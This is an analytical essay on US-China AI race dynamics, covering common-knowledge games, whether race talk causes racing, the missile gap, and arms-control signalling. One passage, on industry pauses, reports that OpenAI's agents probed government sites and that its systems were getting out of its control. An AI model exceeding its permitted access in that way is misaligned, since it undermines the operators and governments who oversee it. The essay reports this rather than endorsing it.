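In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said in response that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Transformer, which describes these reactions, also mentions a report that Bessent might lead official talks with China on AI.

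Kelly thought that China wanted to frighten Americans into slowing down. If Mint's account is right, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman made nearly the same accusation in his reply to Amodei, saying that Americans were using fear to hold China back. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports comments that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, made to the New York Times. Gao read Chen's article as a sign that Beijing would enter official talks on AI safety as an adversary rather than a partner.

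Suspicion of this kind can cause a race between two governments that both fear AI. Suppose each privately puts the shared cost at 8, which makes its belief threshold one quarter, and would hold back if it thought the other's fear was likely enough to be real. If each visibly gives the other's warnings a 30 percent chance of being sincere, both can hold back and get 6. If each gives them only a 20 percent chance, both race and get −2. In this example, the governments can avoid a race without trusting each other much, but not if they dismiss each other's warnings altogether.

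Some American fear of AI is clearly sincere. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over work on AI that improves itself, the same kind of work that Tang plans to do at Z.AI, and people seldom give up such jobs to help their country slow a rival. But Coxon does not speak for the American government. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and promised that the United States would stay ahead. Beijing may be right if it believes that the White House is not very afraid of AI.

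### Three possibilities

It could be common knowledge between Washington and Beijing that they are racing, or common knowledge only within Washington, or each government could be mistaken about what the other believes. The evidence supports a different answer for the general contest than for a race to AGI.

| Possibility | A contest to lead in AI | A race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge between the capitals | Close to true | Little evidence |
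| Common knowledge only within Washington | No, because Chinese officials describe a contest too | Many there assume it, but others openly dispute it |
| Each is mistaken about the other's belief | Little evidence | Plausible but unproven |

Both governments have described the contest in their most authoritative plans, and their presidents have discussed AI in person, so an official in either capital would find it hard to believe that the other side was unaware of it. Chinese diplomats object to the language. When a reporter asked in June 2026 about claims of a race between the two countries, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning replied that AI should not "become a tool for competition and confrontation", according to Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026). But she was describing what AI should not become, and did not deny that the two countries were competing.

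The case for the second possibility rests on how people in Washington talk. Transformer reported that many of the most influential people there and in Silicon Valley treat an AI race with China as a fact. Sheehan and a colleague wrote that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning, which assumes there is a race. But Trivium China reported in March 2026 that American policymakers were still "hotly debating" Beijing's intentions. A race to AGI cannot be common knowledge among people who disagree about whether there is one. It could still be common p-belief with a moderate p, if most officials think such a race is fairly likely and expect their colleagues to agree. That could be enough to keep Washington racing. With a belief threshold of two thirds, a government races if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

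The third possibility is that each government is wrong about the other. Washington may overestimate how much Beijing cares about reaching AGI first. The AI+ initiative, the brief mention of general AI in the Five-Year Plan, and the lack of a central computing effort all support this. Beijing may think that American warnings about AI are only a way to keep China behind. The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei suggests this, but a spokesman might make that accusation without believing it.

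The facts behind both beliefs may be changing. If the Chinese state responds to each new American model as it responded to Mythos, Americans who expect a race will be closer to right, even if they were wrong in 2025. Beijing's use of its computing power would be better evidence of its intentions than another speech. If the government builds very large clusters and gives them to a single national project, it will probably be racing to AGI, whatever its planners write about industrial applications. If it has plenty of advanced chips and still spreads them among factories, hospitals and schools, the Americans who thought it was racing to AGI were probably mistaken.

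## Does talk of a race cause racing?

People who worry about race talk often call it self-fulfilling. In terms of the games described earlier, they claim that public talk makes each government think the other is less likely to show restraint, which pushes a willing government's estimate below its belief threshold. A government might lower its estimate because it believes the speaker, or only because it thinks its rival believes the speaker.

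Talk of a race can cause a government to race only if its confidence in its rival's restraint starts above the threshold for holding back and the talk lowers it below that threshold. With a threshold of two thirds, a government whose confidence drops from 75 to 60 percent will start to race. One that drops from 90 to 75 percent will still hold back, and one that was at 50 percent was going to race anyway. If the shared danger is large enough to lower the threshold to one quarter, a government will hold back even if its confidence drops from 75 to 30 percent.

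Talk can also encourage racing without changing what either government expects of the other. It can convince a leader that coming first is worth more than he thought, which raises the threshold itself. Or it can persuade a legislature to fund a programme the leader already wanted.

### Who has made the claim, and on what evidence?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated the race narrative as a risk in its own right, alongside the risks of an actual race, such as less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. But they acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. If talk of a race follows changes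 like these, it cannot have caused them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), later a chapter in a 2026 book. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to Transformer, he thinks the fiction is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains a longer statement of the same case, which argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that many of the people promoting the story stand to profit from it, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

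This is evidence about where the talk comes from and who gains from it, but it does not show that the talk has caused any government to race. The two halves of the argument are also in tension, because evidence that China is not racing is also evidence that the talk has not yet made it race. Sam Altman was telling American officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, yet in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that a race to AGI had not begun, though some people believed it had.

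Writing with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, they still found it far from clear that the two countries were racing. They saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to beat China to AGI would be unlikely to do that. So nine years of race talk have not consistently produced racing, even in Washington, where the talk is loudest.

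Rendall and colleagues nonetheless warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Contributors to a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge University make a similar prediction. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that they think the framing's power to fulfil itself matters more than its accuracy. These warnings about what might happen are reasonable, but the most direct evidence that talk has already had an effect is still the Chinese participant's complaint in Shanghai that the American AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety guardrails.

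### How one speaker can start a conflict

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, worked out how a third party could cause a conflict between two leaders just by speaking in public. In their model, each leader chooses between a hawkish and a dovish action, which here can stand for racing and restraint. A leader who races alone gains m, and a leader who restrains alone loses d. Racing also has a cost, k, which differs between leaders and which each keeps private. The payoffs to one leader are:

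| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −d |
| Race | m − k | −k |

If d is larger than m, each leader has more reason to race when the other is likely to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 2, d is 6, and each leader's cost, k, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A leader whose cost is below 2 is a committed racer, and one whose cost is above 6 will hold back whatever his rival does. Leaders in between are playing an assurance game. A leader with a cost of 4 will hold back if he is at least 50 percent confident that his rival will.

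When nobody else speaks, the model has only one equilibrium. Each leader races if his cost of racing is below 3.3, so each has a 33 percent chance of racing. If Washington's cost is 4, it sees a 67 percent chance that Beijing will hold back, and it holds back too.

A third player, a provocateur in Washington, wants the United States to race but would prefer China to hold back, and both leaders know this. He is enough of an insider to know Washington's cost, but not Beijing's. He can use only cheap talk, and only in public.

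Baliga and Sjöström show that there is an equilibrium in which he speaks only when doing so will make Washington race instead of holding back. With these numbers, he speaks when Washington's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. So when Beijing hears him, it concludes that Washington will race, and it races too unless its own cost is above 6. The chance that Beijing holds back falls to 40 percent. If Washington's cost is 4, it needs that chance to be at least 50 percent to hold back, so it races, as Beijing expected. Neither leader has learned anything about the technology, and both would have preferred to hold back together.

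| Outcome | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 44% | 36% |
| Only one races | 44% | 46% |
| Both race | 11% | 18% |

The provocateur speaks only about 10 percent of the time, but his silence also does some harm. When he is silent, Beijing infers that Washington is not one of the governments he could have tipped into racing. Those governments would have held back if left alone, so the remaining ones are more dangerous on average, and Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will race rises from 33 to 38 percent. Baliga and Sjöström compare his silence to that of the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story, whose failure to bark was a clue.

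Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their costs, but they would find it hard to agree to ignore him. Each wants the other to hold back whatever he plans to do himself, so a leader's appeal for calm is not evidence that he will hold back. A leader who does not respond to a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he had failed to resolve the hostage crisis in Iran. They show that if voters reward a tough response enough, and some further conditions hold, the hostile outcome becomes the only equilibrium after a provocation.

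### When a provocation fails

If AI is a true prisoner's dilemma, each government would race whatever its rival did, so talk of a race cannot be what makes them race.

The provocateur also has no influence if m is larger than d, because a leader who expects his rival to race would then rather back down than race too. Anything the provocateur said to make Beijing more aggressive would make Washington more cautious, which is the opposite of what he wants. A pacifist can have an effect in this situation. By holding a peace rally in Washington he would get Washington to back down, but only by emboldening Beijing. When d is larger than m, the pacifist has no influence, because he would call for calm whatever he knew about Washington, so Beijing would learn nothing from it.

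That last point also limits how well the model fits AI companies. The provocateur's words carry information because he sometimes stays silent to avoid provoking Beijing needlessly. An executive looking for a defence contract has little reason to be so careful. If he warns about China every year, whatever the president is thinking, Beijing can learn nothing about the president from him. Someone close to the president who rarely mentioned China and then suddenly called for a race would be more alarming.

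A less well-informed speaker might misjudge the situation and provoke Beijing into racing while Washington continues to hold back, which is the outcome he least wants. The model also always has another equilibrium, in which both leaders ignore his statements, so it shows that talk can cause a conflict but not how often it does.

Baliga and Sjöström's examples come from violent conflicts. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped set off the Second Intifada. In December 2001, militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India then mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from its Afghan border to its Indian one. These cases fit the model, but an armed attack is a much stronger provocation than a speech. It can also be hard to tell whether a real conflict has the structure that lets a provocateur succeed. Baliga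 and Sjöström cite research that found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

### What have games and experiments tested?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours. In the basic design, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and allocates its research effort without knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep some actions secret. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or AI governance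 or were training to do so.

Races were common in the games. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. The companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. In most games governments competed through their companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. The losing side often used force to stop the other side from deploying its system.

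None of this shows what race talk does, because nobody varied how much of it the players heard. The designers built the game to resemble a race and gave each team its own conditions for winning, so some racing was almost inevitable. The findings are also the impressions of three facilitators, who had helped to design the game and decided the results of the players' actions. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. If anything, the findings suggest that seeing a rival's progress can be enough to cause racing, since companies raced when research was public. A later version of the game, which the designers introduced in 2023 and left out of the study, added a "policy tree" with more detailed options for governing AI, which is useful for studying regulation but does not test the effect of race talk either.

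The closest thing to a test is Jansson and Eriksson's second experiment with Swedish students, which did not involve AI. The students cooperated far more with partners labelled "high trusters", although they knew that the labels were random. A public description can therefore change what people do even when everyone knows it is meaningless. Calling a rival government a racer might have a similar effect, but the students had almost no other information about their partners, while governments have intelligence agencies, trade figures and years of experience of each other.

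None of these studies isolates the effect of publicity on racing. A better experiment would give all the players the same private information about their rival's progress, and then announce to half of the pairs, in front of both players, that a race was under way. If those pairs raced more, the announcement would be the cause. Survey experiments can show whether race language makes voters more willing to pay for AI or to drop safety rules, but not whether it changes what a rival government expects, which is the central part of the claim.

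### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is the best-known case of talk of a race leading a country to race when it was already ahead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of the gap in the Senate and again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

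The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fear of a missile gap, perhaps because he hoped that it would make the United States more cautious. In November 1959 he boasted that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Soviet leaders knew that there was no gap in their favour, but they could learn from American claims how frightened Americans were. Chinese officials are in a similar position when they read that China is racing to AGI.

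In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. According to later accounts, about four were ready for use. The United States already had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines. It kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles.

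Much of this build-up had causes other than the public alarm. The Navy began work on its submarine missiles before Sputnik. Secret intelligence estimates were also too high, and one from February 1960 still predicted 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961, so American officials would have been worried even if Alsop had written nothing. President Eisenhower heard as much race talk as anyone but discounted much of it because he had better information. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, though he could not publish this evidence without admitting to the flights.

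Kennedy's decisions point to domestic politics as a cause of the build-up. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the missile programmes. The build-up continued after the September estimate had removed most of the remaining doubt. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the historian Desmond Ball attributed the size of the force largely to bargaining between the White House, the Pentagon, the armed services and Congress. The journalist David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that some of Kennedy's advisers thought about 450 Minutemen would be enough. McNamara agreed with them, but asked for 950 because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

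McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it lacked reliable information about how many the Soviet Union would build, and so had prepared for the worst case. He had an interest in making the decision sound prudent, but his explanation and Ball's could both be partly right.

Historians attribute a limited part of the American missile buildup to the public's belief in a missile gap. That belief made a smaller force harder to defend in Congress, even after people stopped believing in the gap. The missile gap is weaker evidence that talk causes racing by changing what each side expects of the other, because Kennedy's government kept building missiles after it learned how few the Soviet Union had.

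One episode from the end of the period comes closer to testing the effect of publicity alone. On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but the speech revealed to him and the rest of the world that the US government knew too. He could no longer bluff about his missile strength, and the following year he sent missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to correct the imbalance, as well as to protect Cuba from invasion. If they are right, a public statement of something both leaderships already knew contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

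### Other reasons to race

Governments can learn about a rival without listening to its speeches. Chinese officials can read about the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend on data centres, and their engineers can test many American models. Mythos, Anthropic's system for finding security flaws, would probably have alarmed the Chinese government even if Americans had never talked about a race.

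Profit also explains much of the racing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers and researchers even if China had no AI industry. Talk about China may affect how carefully they work more than how fast. If a safety law fails because of warnings about China, companies take fewer precautions, even if neither government has changed its view of the other.

Leaders may also ignore much of what they hear. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. A leader who does not believe in superintelligence is unlikely to race for it because of a speech. That disbelief may not last, since each new model makes the idea easier to believe, so race talk that had little effect in 2017 might have more in 2027.

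These explanations are hard to separate because the talk, the spending and the new models tend to arrive together. It helps to look at cases where one changes without the others. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 was full of official race talk, but the Five-Year Plan that the Chinese government published eight months later mentioned general AI only briefly. Mythos was a jump in capability, and the Chinese response seems to have been quick and specific. These cases suggest that Beijing pays more attention to the models American companies build than to official American statements, though two cases are weak evidence and the Action Plan also contained real policies.

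Better evidence would come from a dispute over a fact that both governments already knew privately. If they changed their spending, secrecy or use of chips only after an official stated the fact in public, publicity would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check internal records to see whether officials who asked for a faster programme cited the other side's speeches or its data centres. The profit explanation is easier to check. If officials in Washington stopped talking about China for a year and American companies kept up the same pace, competition with each other would probably be driving them.

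## Can restraint be made common knowledge?

If a provocateur's public statements can start a conflict, two governments might be able to prevent one by talking to each other. Baliga and Sjöström, who later devised the provocateur model, studied this possibility in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). They found that a tiny chance that the other side is committed to racing can make an arms race certain, and that cheap talk can then make the race unlikely.

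### How a small doubt spreads

As in the later model, a leader gains m by racing alone, loses d by holding back alone, and loses a private amount, k, whenever he races. Here d is larger than any possible k, so every leader would race if he were sure his rival would.

Suppose m is 0.1, d is 12, and each leader's cost k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Only leaders with a cost below 0.1 are committed racers, which is 1 percent. But a leader who sees a 1 percent chance of being left behind will also race if their cost is below about 0.22, so 2.2 percent race. Leaders who foresee this will race if their cost is below 0.36, so 3.6 percent race. After ten steps of this reasoning the share is 30 percent, and after seventeen it is 100 percent. Both leaders then race, even though there is a 98 percent chance that neither is a committed racer.

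The doubt spreads this far only if each level of reluctance has enough leaders to alarm those who are slightly more reluctant. Formally, the chance that a leader's cost is below k must be at least k/d for every k. Suppose instead that high costs are much more common, with a chance of (k/10)² that a cost is below k, and that m is 1, so that committed racers are again 1 percent. Then, in one equilibrium, only 1.3 percent of leaders race.

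Both leaders' costs also have to be private. If one leader's cost were common knowledge and high enough, the two could almost always hold back. One government could therefore largely secure mutual restraint by making its own aims plain.

### What talk can achieve

Now let each leader announce "dove" or "hawk" before choosing. Every leader wants his rival to hold back, whatever he plans to do himself, so one might expect them all to say "dove" and nobody to learn anything. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which they do not all say it. With the numbers above (1 percent committed racers), it works like this:

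- Very tough leaders, with costs below about 1.5, say "dove" and then race. They are 15 percent of the total and include the committed racers.
- Fairly tough leaders, with costs between 1.5 and 2.05, say "hawk". They are 5 percent.
- The other 80 percent say "dove", and hold back if the rival says it too.

Two leaders who both say "hawk" hold back, because each has shown that he is not a committed racer. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both race. Fairly tough leaders accept this because they most want to match their rival's choice, and by saying "hawk" they learn what he will do.

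The doubt stops spreading because the fairly tough honestly identify themselves. If everyone with a cost below 2.05 might be claiming to be a dove, a leader would see a 20.5 percent chance of facing a racer, leaders with costs up to 2.5 would race too, and the doubt would keep spreading as before. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, the chance that a self-declared dove will race is 16 percent, which is low enough for all the remaining leaders to hold back.

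The table applies the same equations to different values of m, keeping d at 12.

| Committed racers | Both hold back, without talk | Both hold back, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 0% | 63% |
| 5% | 0% | 43% |
| 10% | 0% | This equilibrium no longer exists |

So talk is most useful when committed racers are very rare. In the earlier example of Washington and Beijing, the chance of facing one was 10 percent, though the payoffs were different. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the announcements. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results do not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, or to a contest in which moving first brings a large advantage. People who think a few months' lead on AGI would be decisive believe they are in such a contest.

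The historical record fits this mixed picture. In 1912 Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, but Germany refused. In 1935 Britain accepted Hitler's promise to limit his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, and he used the time to arm. Both sides may have been sincere in agreeing to the 1963 test ban. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms agreements with it, as a fairly tough leader might.

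A hostile statement can also be informative because making it is risky. A government that feels threatened may build arms, find new allies or strike first. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) allowed for such responses and found that even cheap talk between adversaries can change what each thinks the other intends. A promise of restraint is harder to believe because it doesn't carry a similar risk of provoking the listener.

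### Signals and inspections

A costly signal is an act that would lower a committed racer's payoff by more than the racer could gain from imitating it. The RAND payoffs suggest how large that loss must be. Suppose Beijing is willing to hold back and will do so if the signal convinces it. If Washington puts the shared cost at 1, it is a committed racer, and fooling Beijing would raise its payoff from 5 to 7, a gain of 2. If Washington puts the shared cost at 3, convincing Beijing would raise its payoff from 3 to 6, a gain of 3. An act that lowers Washington's payoff by 2.5 is therefore worthwhile only in the second case, so Beijing can use it to tell the two apart. It can't learn this from a speech that a committed racer could give at no loss.

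Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army is a sunk cost that also ties the leader's hands: the money is gone whatever happens, and the stronger army makes fighting more attractive than before. Delaying a finished AI model to show restraint would be only a sunk cost. Dismantling a data centre would also tie the owner's hands, because they would have to rebuild it before racing.

Inspections can restrain even a government that talk can't. With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises can't solve it because a government gets 7 from racing alone and only 6 from mutual restraint. But if the rival finds out in time and races too, the racer gets only 5. Holding back is therefore the better choice once the chance of being caught is above one half.

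Yet arms control agreements with inspections are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. Where no level of access can both confirm compliance and keep the state secure, there is no agreement. They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

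The tradeoff could be severe for AI. To confirm that a data centre is not training a superintelligence, an inspector might need to know the centre's location, how its owner protects it and what its chips are computing. A government planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described would want the same information.

Katzke and Futerman argue that checks need not be perfect, and they are also optimistic that checks would not be hard to carry out. They say a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, two conditions under which inspections have worked before. That seems right for a secret government project, but less so for the current leaders, which are companies that train their most capable models in commercial data centres and sell access to them. Inspectors would have to examine the computation in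 those data centres as well as count them.

### A sentence and a sacrifice

In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This is the most quoted example of leaders making a shared danger public. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Reagan had already used the words in his 1984 State of the Union address. The joint statement added a Soviet signature, so each side knew that the other had endorsed the same sentence.

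The statement does well on the five conditions for a public text. The two leaders were in the same building, the sentence is short, and neither could say that a subordinate wrote it. In the RAND model, it is a statement about c rather than a promise about conduct. This makes it useful for correcting one mistake, where both governments fear catastrophe but each thinks the other does not.

Signing the 1985 statement required no sacrifice, and a leader who hoped to win a nuclear war would have signed it too. Reagan and Gorbachev also said that they would not seek military superiority, which was a larger claim and harder to believe. Stronger evidence of restraint came in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The 1985 statement may have helped them reach that agreement, but Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

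Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence on 19 November 2026, after meeting in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks and gave no timetable for the "dialogue" they promised, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February, and the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, calls the sentence an "ancient vow" that the three had recycled. It is as public as it was in 1985, but nothing has yet followed that would require the leaders to give anything up.

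The second precedent is almost the reverse. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research. He asked for nothing in return. The government destroyed its stockpile, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons.

The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before moving to the United States, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work more carefully. He joined several years after Nixon's announcement, so his account is better evidence of what Soviet scientists later believed than of what the leadership thought in 1969.

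Nixon's decision reached Moscow, its meaning was plain, and he had the authority to make it. The United States did destroy weapons, but the Soviet Union could not check that the destruction was complete, and the 1972 treaty did not provide for inspections. The sacrifice was also smaller than it looked, because American officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The United States may also have undermined its own message. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that false intelligence passed to Moscow through double agents may have suggested that the American programme was continuing.

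Soviet leaders willing to forgo the weapons would have had much the same trouble knowing what to believe. It may be that none of this mattered, though, because the actual leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway. In that case, disbelief was a convenient excuse, and they would not have welcomed inspectors.

### Appeals, pledges and pauses

Most public moves towards restraint in AI have come from people outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Roussel and colleagues report polling in which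 64 percent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe.

Governments can learn something about public opinion from the statement, but none of these signatories could promise that a country would hold back. Signing also requires little of a signatory. More than 30,000 people signed the same institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. One was Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

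Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" was more specific. It called for companies and countries to coordinate and asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he instead pointed to a delay at his own company.

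Of these replies, only Altman's included a promise that someone could later check. An evaluator who works inside a company may notice if it speeds up in secret, so letting one in is a costly signal, though a modest one. A company that agrees the frontier needs pacing gives up nothing until it has to slow down, and each chief executive would like his rivals to slow down whether or not he does.

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then already lost some time to pauses in training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest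 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI gave up more by pausing than it would have by making any statement, but the pauses are not quite signals of restraint. OpenAI paused because its systems were getting out of its control, and it did not make its pauses conditional on anyone else pausing. A developer committed to racing would also stop to fix a system it could not control. A rival should therefore learn more from the pauses about how dangerous the technology is than about how OpenAI would behave once it had fixed the problem.

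The White House accord of 29 September had more authority behind it. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not commit anyone to slow down, which Trump had publicly opposed that month.

### Why companies could agree when states do not

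American companies have some advantages over governments in making such promises believable. They work under one legal system, so Congress could make a voluntary pledge legally binding. Their staff move between them and notice when a product is late. An auditor might visit all of them with much less fear that one company will use the findings to plan an attack on another. But unlike states, companies that agree with competitors to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law.

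But a pact among American companies would not resolve the competition with China. If it slowed them all down, Washington might see its lead shrinking and press them to speed up again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the official view in an interview quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs "to continue at the frontier". Beijing cannot treat an American company's pause as US policy when the US government wants the opposite.

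Restraint would spread more easily from governments to companies than the other way around. If the two governments agreed on a limit, each could impose it on its own companies, which would then no longer need to trust each other. The official talks therefore matter more than the pledges, even though the pledges have so far been more specific.

Some people inside the industry have changed what they say. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, ran an advertisement saying that America must win the AI war. On 22 November he published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI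 and ban superintelligence.

### One dialogue with several names

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. According to a Chinese state radio report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they discussed the technology's risks, and China complained about American restrictions.

The talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 began in the United States that September, alongside trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time that there was no formal agreement on AI.

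The two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". A few days later a Chinese spokesman used a third name, the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

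The American name reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". His administration now says "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Both governments know they use different names, and each knows that the other knows, so the disagreement is close to common knowledge. But it is unclear what the American name, "SI", now covers. When Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", he may mean that the country with the best AI industry will prosper, or that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. These are the two contests that officials in Beijing most need to tell apart. If a future agreement limited "SI", each side would also have to learn whether the term included chatbots.

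### What the talks are for

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also warned Americans to have no illusions about their differences with China, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

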